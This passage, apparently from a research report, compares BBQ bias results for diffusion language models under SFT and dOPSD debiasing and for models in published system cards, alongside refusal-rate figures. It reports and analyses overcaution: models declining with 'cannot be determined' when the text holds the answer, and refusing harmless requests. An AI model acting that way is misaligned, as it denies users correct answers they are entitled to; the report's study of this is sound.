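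SFT improved the model's performance on both kinds of question, so it did not over-correct. This is probably because half of the training questions had an answer in the text, so the model practiced answering as well as declining. Without a penalty, dOPSD lowered disambiguated accuracy by 0.8 points, a small but statistically significant drop. Adding the penalty more than reversed this drop and reduced bias further.

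Judging by the mathematics scores, the lost utility seems to come from the training method. SFT left GSM8K accuracy about the same, while all four versions of dOPSD lowered it by 3.2 to 4.6 points. The version without a fairness penalty lost 3.6 points, so the penalty cannot explain most of the loss. dOPSD may lower accuracy because it trains the model on its whole response, including the reasoning, whereas SFT trained it on only the five tokens of the final answer. dOPSD also took 951 minutes on eight processors, compared with five minutes for SFT.

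The two other models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, showed the same contrast. Every version of dOPSD significantly lowered their mathematics scores, and no version of SFT did. However, Dream-7B's accuracy at following instructions fell from 67.9 to about 63 per cent after SFT with two of the three penalties. Saito and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Results across 24 sampling settings

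A diffusion model's answers also depend on how it fills in the text. Saito and colleagues varied three controls:

- the length of the block that the model works on at one time (8, 32 or 128 tokens)
- the average number of tokens it fills in at each step (1, 2, 4 or 8)
- the rule for choosing which positions to fill first (two options)

This gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 settings. LLaDA-8B's disambiguated bias score stayed close to zero throughout, but its ambiguous score varied:

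| Training | Lowest ambiguous bias | Highest ambiguous bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.153 |
| SFT | 0.006 | 0.169 |
| dOPSD | 0.049 | 0.118 |
| dOPSD with penalty | 0.007 | 0.040 |

SFT usually scored lower than dOPSD, but its results were less stable. Its worst score came when the model filled a block of eight tokens in one step, which is fast but prevents it from taking neighbouring words into account. The untreated model scored 0.130 at that setting, so SFT appears to have increased the bias.

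That comparison is unreliable, however, because the bias score leaves out responses with no readable final answer, which made up 41.3 per cent of the SFT model's responses and 19.8 per cent of the untreated model's. Adding the fairness penalty to SFT reduced the score at that setting to 0.037 and the share of unreadable responses to 0.6 per cent. But the same penalty raised LLaDA-1.5's score there from 0.058 to 0.103. A developer who speeds up a debiased diffusion model therefore needs to test its bias again.

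### BBQ results in developers' system cards

The best public evidence on the largest models comes from system cards, the reports on safety and ability that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives BBQ results for four of the company's models:

| Model | Ambiguous accuracy | Ambiguous bias | Disambiguated accuracy | Disambiguated bias |
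|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03% | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.02% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55% | 72.4% | 1.77% |

All four models almost always decline when the text leaves the question open, but when the text gives the answer, they get between 10 and 28 per cent of questions wrong. Poor reading ability probably doesn't explain these errors, since the untreated LLaDA-8B, a much weaker model, got 94.2 per cent of such questions right. The LLaDA-8B test used different instructions and samples, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

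Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have negative disambiguated scores, which indicate over-correction. Anthropic says the models are only marginally more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one.

As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.1 answered 1,000 disambiguated questions, half with answers that fit a stereotype, and that all of its 101 errors were "unknown" answers. A bias score of about −1 per cent would then mean that it declined 55 of the 500 questions whose answers fit a stereotype and 46 of the other 500. The score would reflect the small gap between those two numbers, but not the fact that the model declined about a tenth of each type. The card does not separate "unknown" answers from those that named the wrong person, so the real split may differ.

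Sonnet 5 has the lowest accuracy on disambiguated questions, but its bias score is positive. If all its errors came from avoiding stereotyped answers, the score would be negative, so over-correction cannot explain all of them.

The card does not identify which stage of training caused any of these results, so they do not show that debiasing lowered disambiguated accuracy or that in-training methods were responsible. Some differences between models may also come from the test conditions, because Anthropic turned off extended reasoning except in models that always use it.

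Mythos 5.1 was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than Mythos 5 on disambiguated questions and no less accurate on ambiguous ones. A model can therefore get better at using the text without guessing more when information is missing.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) describes its results on safety, user wellbeing and bias as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

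### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also be over-cautious by refusing a harmless request outright. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgemental caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely. This comparison covers sensitive topics in general, so it does not show how Astra treats questions about particular social groups.

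Anthropic's figures on political requests are more specific, though they too concern opinions rather than groups such as women or older people. The company tested 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing political positions. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1 per cent of the prompts and Mythos 5 refused 5.1 per cent. Mythos 5.1 refused less and was also more even-handed, giving both sides responses of similar depth and quality in 98.3 per cent of cases, compared with 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5.

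But a low refusal rate does not rule out over-correction. Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Mythos 5 in areas including bias, yet the model got 15.9 per cent of BBQ's disambiguated questions wrong. Answering "cannot be determined" may not count as a refusal, even though it is just as unhelpful when the text contains the answer.
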